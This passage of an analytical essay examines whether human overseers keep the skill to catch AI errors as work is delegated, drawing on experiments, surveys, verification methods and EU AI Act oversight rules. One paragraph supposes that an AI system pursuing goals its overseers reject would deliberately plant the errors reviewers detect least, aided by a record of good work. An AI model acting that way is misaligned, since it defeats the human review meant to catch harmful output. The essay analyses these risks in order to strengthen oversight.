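4. Employers, schools and professions adapt, so fewer people learn the work at all.
5. Oversight therefore weakens just as AI systems take on more responsibility.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a similar worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). Every generation so far has had to teach the next how to run a civilisation, because only people could run one. Capable machines remove that practical reason to learn. Russell thought the resulting loss of know-how would be very hard to reverse, and that preventing it would take a cultural change, because engineering alone can't make people want to stay capable.

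Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. People could therefore lose influence even if they kept all their skills, because their work was no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI system is deceptive or seeks power. They cite Russell's book for a different point, that AI may pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do.

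Both works are arguments about the future. The evidence on whether people can oversee AI comes from experiments and surveys, nearly all of them short.

### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

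In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the tempting wrong answer about half the time. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they accepted it 80% of the time. They were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%).

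The 80% figure makes people look more gullible than they were. More than half of the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have made a mistake anyway. Using the chatbot was also reasonable, because at the accuracy rates in this experiment, it would improve people's overall results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, and these people were bad at that.

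Lack of effort explains part of the failure. In the third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without the payments and feedback. They can't have become much better at reasoning in a few minutes, so they must have been checking more carefully. Ability seems to matter as well, since people who did better on a short intelligence test were generally less likely to fall for the wrong answers. Time matters too. When people had 30 seconds per question, they corrected only 6% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

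Professionals can also miss AI's mistakes. *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* (Romero, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On work beyond the AI's abilities, its answers looked polished but were subtly wrong, and consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't.

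Outside experiments, people often don't try to check. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people. The workers said they had thought critically in about 60% of them. They were less likely to say so when confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when confident in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the result.

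These are self-reports, and trusting AI with an easy task may be good judgment. The more worrying cases are people who accepted what the AI wrote because they doubted their own ability, for example to write a legal letter. An overseer who had never learned the work would probably do the same. Lee and colleagues also warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may by then be out of practice.

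These studies show that people miss many errors even before any decline in their ability to spot them. None shows that delegation made anyone worse at spotting errors, because none followed people as their skills changed.

### Does checking depend on doing?

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, its AI system, and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so most were still supervising closely.

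Some engineers worried about what the researchers call the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which requires the coding skills that may fade through using it. One senior engineer felt safe because they had learned to program the hard way and usually knew what a good answer should look like. It took experience to see the danger in another of Claude's proposals, which a security engineer described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might suggest.

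Other engineers disagreed. One said their skills were certainly fading but could come back if needed. Another thought working with Claude had sped up their learning. Several compared the change to earlier ones in programming. Most programmers today can't write the low-level instructions a computer carries out, because a program called a compiler produces them from more readable code.

That comparison is only partly reassuring. A compiler follows fixed rules and very rarely makes a mistake, so programmers rarely need to check its output. An AI system has to interpret vague requests, and a wrong interpretation can still produce working code.

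The interviews are useful for understanding how overseers see the problem, but they can't settle who is right. The participants volunteered, their employer sells the product, and their answers weren't anonymous. Nobody tested their skills. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German university whether they could check answers themselves, including answers from AI. They repeated the survey twice over about six months, during which the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. These are the shares who felt able to check:

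| Type of problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Difficult | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Complex | 65% | 73% | 59% |

The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and the group partly changed each time. For difficult problems, the drop between the first and third surveys amounts to about three people. There was no comparison group without AI.

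Even a large, reliable drop in confidence would be hard to interpret, because confidence can fall without skill falling. People might feel less able to check AI output because they have become worse at it, or because they have seen enough AI mistakes to realise how difficult it is. The second kind of doubt would make them better overseers. On the hardest problem in the third survey, 94% of those who had used ChatGPT thought the answer was correct, while only 48% of the submitted answers were. The second figure appears to cover all participants, not just ChatGPT users, so the real gap could be smaller.

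Hümmer and colleagues suggest a better measure, which is whether people can find errors deliberately planted in AI solutions. To test whether people must keep doing a task to stay good at checking it, researchers could have half of a group of skilled workers do the task by hand for several months while the other half only review AI's attempts at it. Both groups would then look for the same planted errors. The closest existing evidence is the experiment in which programmers who learned a new library without AI did better on questions about finding errors. That experiment concerns never-skilling, so it doesn't show how quickly an experienced reviewer would lose the ability to spot errors, or whether regular reviewing would maintain it.

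### How employers adapt

An employer can rely for years on overseers who learned the work before AI, much as Bainbridge saw automated plants rely on operators who had learned the work before automation. Whether overseers' judgment survives delegation therefore depends heavily on whether employers keep training people to replace those overseers.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect they won't. One is "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to teach it. Skills could then become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them, which would push firms towards AI even sooner. The other reason is competition. Suppose two accounting firms use the same AI system, and one has its staff redo a tenth of the accounts by hand to stay in practice. Its prices will be higher, and clients won't see any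 benefit until something goes wrong.

Some evidence suggests that supervision is getting lighter. Anthropic compared records of its staff's coding sessions from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. This could be a sensible response to a better model, and the records don't show whether more mistakes got through. Some senior engineers also said that junior colleagues brought them fewer questions. One found this sad but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

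Firms that hire fewer beginners may eventually run short of overseers as well as experts. In the models of lock-in, a profession may not regain its skills just because AI becomes less attractive. But organisations won't necessarily lose these skills, since the law can require them to provide practice, as it does for airline pilots.

### Better AI and worse checking

Weaker checking may not matter if the AI makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes errors in 5% of its outputs and its reviewers catch 80% of them. The system then improves, while the reviewers get out of practice:

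| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 4 |

By this measure, the better system with the worse reviewers is clearly safer. Even if the firm now dismissed all the reviewers, it would let through only 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, the same as before.

The comparison assumes the amount of work stays the same. If the firm produces more than two and a half times as much with the better system, more errors get through in total. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

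It also assumes that errors are independent. When one accountant misreads a tax rule, that accountant's clients suffer. If most accountants use the same AI system and it misreads the rule, clients across the country may file wrong returns in the same week. Second opinions would also catch fewer mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, only 16% get past both. If they learned the job from the same AI system and miss the same errors, 40% still get through.

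Some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose the 10 errors that originally got through cost $1,000 each, $10,000 in total. If three of the four that get through now also cost $1,000 but the fourth costs $1 million, the improved system does about a hundred times as much damage. Reviewers also get little practice at catching rare errors. Someone who checks 20 outputs a day sees an average of one error a day when 5% are wrong, but only one per working week when 1% are wrong. They may never have seen a severe error before they need to stop one.

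Average detection rates are a poor guide when errors are deliberate. Reviewers might catch 60% of accidental errors but only 10% of one particular kind, such as a misleading assumption buried in a long report. An attacker who had tampered with the system would choose that kind, and so would an AI system pursuing a goal that its overseers would reject. Reviewers would then miss nine out of ten of these errors, however rarely the system made accidental ones. A long record of good work could make the deliberate errors easier to get past reviewers, since people who trust AI more are more likely to accept its wrong answers.

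### Can people check work they couldn't do?

The argument is weaker if people can oversee work without being able to do it. Checking work is often much easier than doing it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Anthropic's engineers tended to delegate tasks whose results they could check easily. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 125 of the 319 workers described checking AI's output against fairly objective criteria, such as whether code ran without errors.

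But somebody still has to choose the criteria. Code can run without errors and still leave customers' passwords exposed, and a reviewer who has never dealt with a security breach may not think to check for that. For some tasks, checking is no easier than doing the work. It may take years to find out whether a company's strategy was good, and judging it in advance takes much the same knowledge as devising it. If people delegate the easily checked tasks first, the tasks that AI takes over later will tend to be harder to oversee.

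AI can also help people check. Suppose a second AI system reviews 1,000 outputs that contain 10 errors. It flags 9 of the errors, along with 50 outputs that are fine. A person then checks 59 outputs instead of 1,000. If they recognise 80% of the real errors they see, about 3 errors get through, compared with 4 when out-of-practice reviewers work alone. This could help a great deal, especially if the second system also explains the suspected error in each output it flags.

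The person still needs to know enough to decide which system is right when the two disagree. If the person accepts whatever the second system reports, they add nothing. The person also can't see the errors that both systems miss, and there will be more of these if the systems learned from similar data. Skilled people could limit this problem by also checking some of the unflagged outputs.

In mathematics and some kinds of software, a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, can do most of the checking. It tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If the proof passes, people don't need to be able to follow it, no matter how long it is or who or what wrote it. They only need to judge whether it proves the right statement.

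Checking that a formal statement captures what people want can be harder than it sounds. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists of numbers correctly, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Somebody has to notice that the statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof about a bridge or a medical device also depends on assumptions about the physical world, which the proof checker can't test. Most decisions that people might delegate, such as whom to hire, can't be reduced to a formal statement that everyone accepts.

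Perhaps most people could safely lose a skill as long as a few trained experts kept it. Most airline passengers, for example, can't investigate a crash and don't need to. Similarly, a small group of experts could check random samples of AI's work and publish the results. If 1% of a system's outputs were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimated error rate between about 0.4% and 1.6%, even if the system produced millions of outputs a day.

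Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. The experts would need to understand the work deeply enough to know where to look. They would also need successors, regular unaided practice and enough independence to report bad news. Everyone else would have to recognise when to call them in and be willing to act on their findings. A small corps of experts could do a lot, but only if somebody deliberately maintained it, because an ordinary labour market might not.

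### Judgment about goals

Even if AI could do and check all the technical work, people might still want to decide what that work was for. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) propose that people set goals and make judgments about values and context, while AI finds patterns and makes predictions. They think the danger lies in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over work without deciding which judgments to keep, rather than in the loss of particular skills. The paper is a position statement and doesn't test whether this division of labour would work.

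Having AI systems do the work while people judge the goals is appealing because the two tasks often take different knowledge. A patient deciding whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh treatment doesn't need to know how to give it, but does need to know what it is like and how likely it is to work. If an AI system supplies all of that information, the patient can't easily tell whether it has left out an option or made one sound better than it is.

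People also notice problems with a goal because they know the situation. Suppose a town council asks an AI system for the cheapest way to reduce road deaths, and it recommends closing a bridge. A councillor who has worked in the neighbourhood may realise that elderly residents cross the bridge to reach their clinic. A technical check would miss this problem because the system did what the council asked. Doing the work can also change what people want from it. Someone drafting a policy may discover halfway through that they disagree with it, which is less likely if they only read the finished version.

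It isn't clear whether people will keep these judgments for themselves. Anthropic's engineers said they usually kept high-level design and decisions that required "taste", but many said the boundary was moving. Between February and August 2025, the share of coding sessions in which staff used Claude for design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. Even 10% is a small share, and asking for help with a plan doesn't mean letting Claude choose the goal. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, only 6 of the 319 workers described setting a goal as part of thinking critically about AI, though others may have done it without mentioning it.

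### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

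These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for hiring, grading students and assessing people's credit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the amendments were still a proposal, lists human oversight among the requirements to be postponed.

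The duty of competence could help preserve skills, because an employer that must have a competent overseer has a reason to train one. But the Act doesn't require overseers to practise without AI or to prove that they can still find errors, whereas pilots must regularly prove that they can fly. An employer might consider a short course enough training, even for someone who had never done the work. The duties also cover only high-risk uses, so they exclude most office work and programming.

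Regulators or employers could test overseers by planting known errors in the work they review. Airport security software already tests screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. An employer would need to plant about 80 errors before a reviewer's detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, and another 80 afterwards, to have an 80% chance of noticing the fall. That is practical if the reviewer checks hundreds of outputs a week. The test would measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error its designers thought to plant, so the designers would need to understand the work very well themselves.
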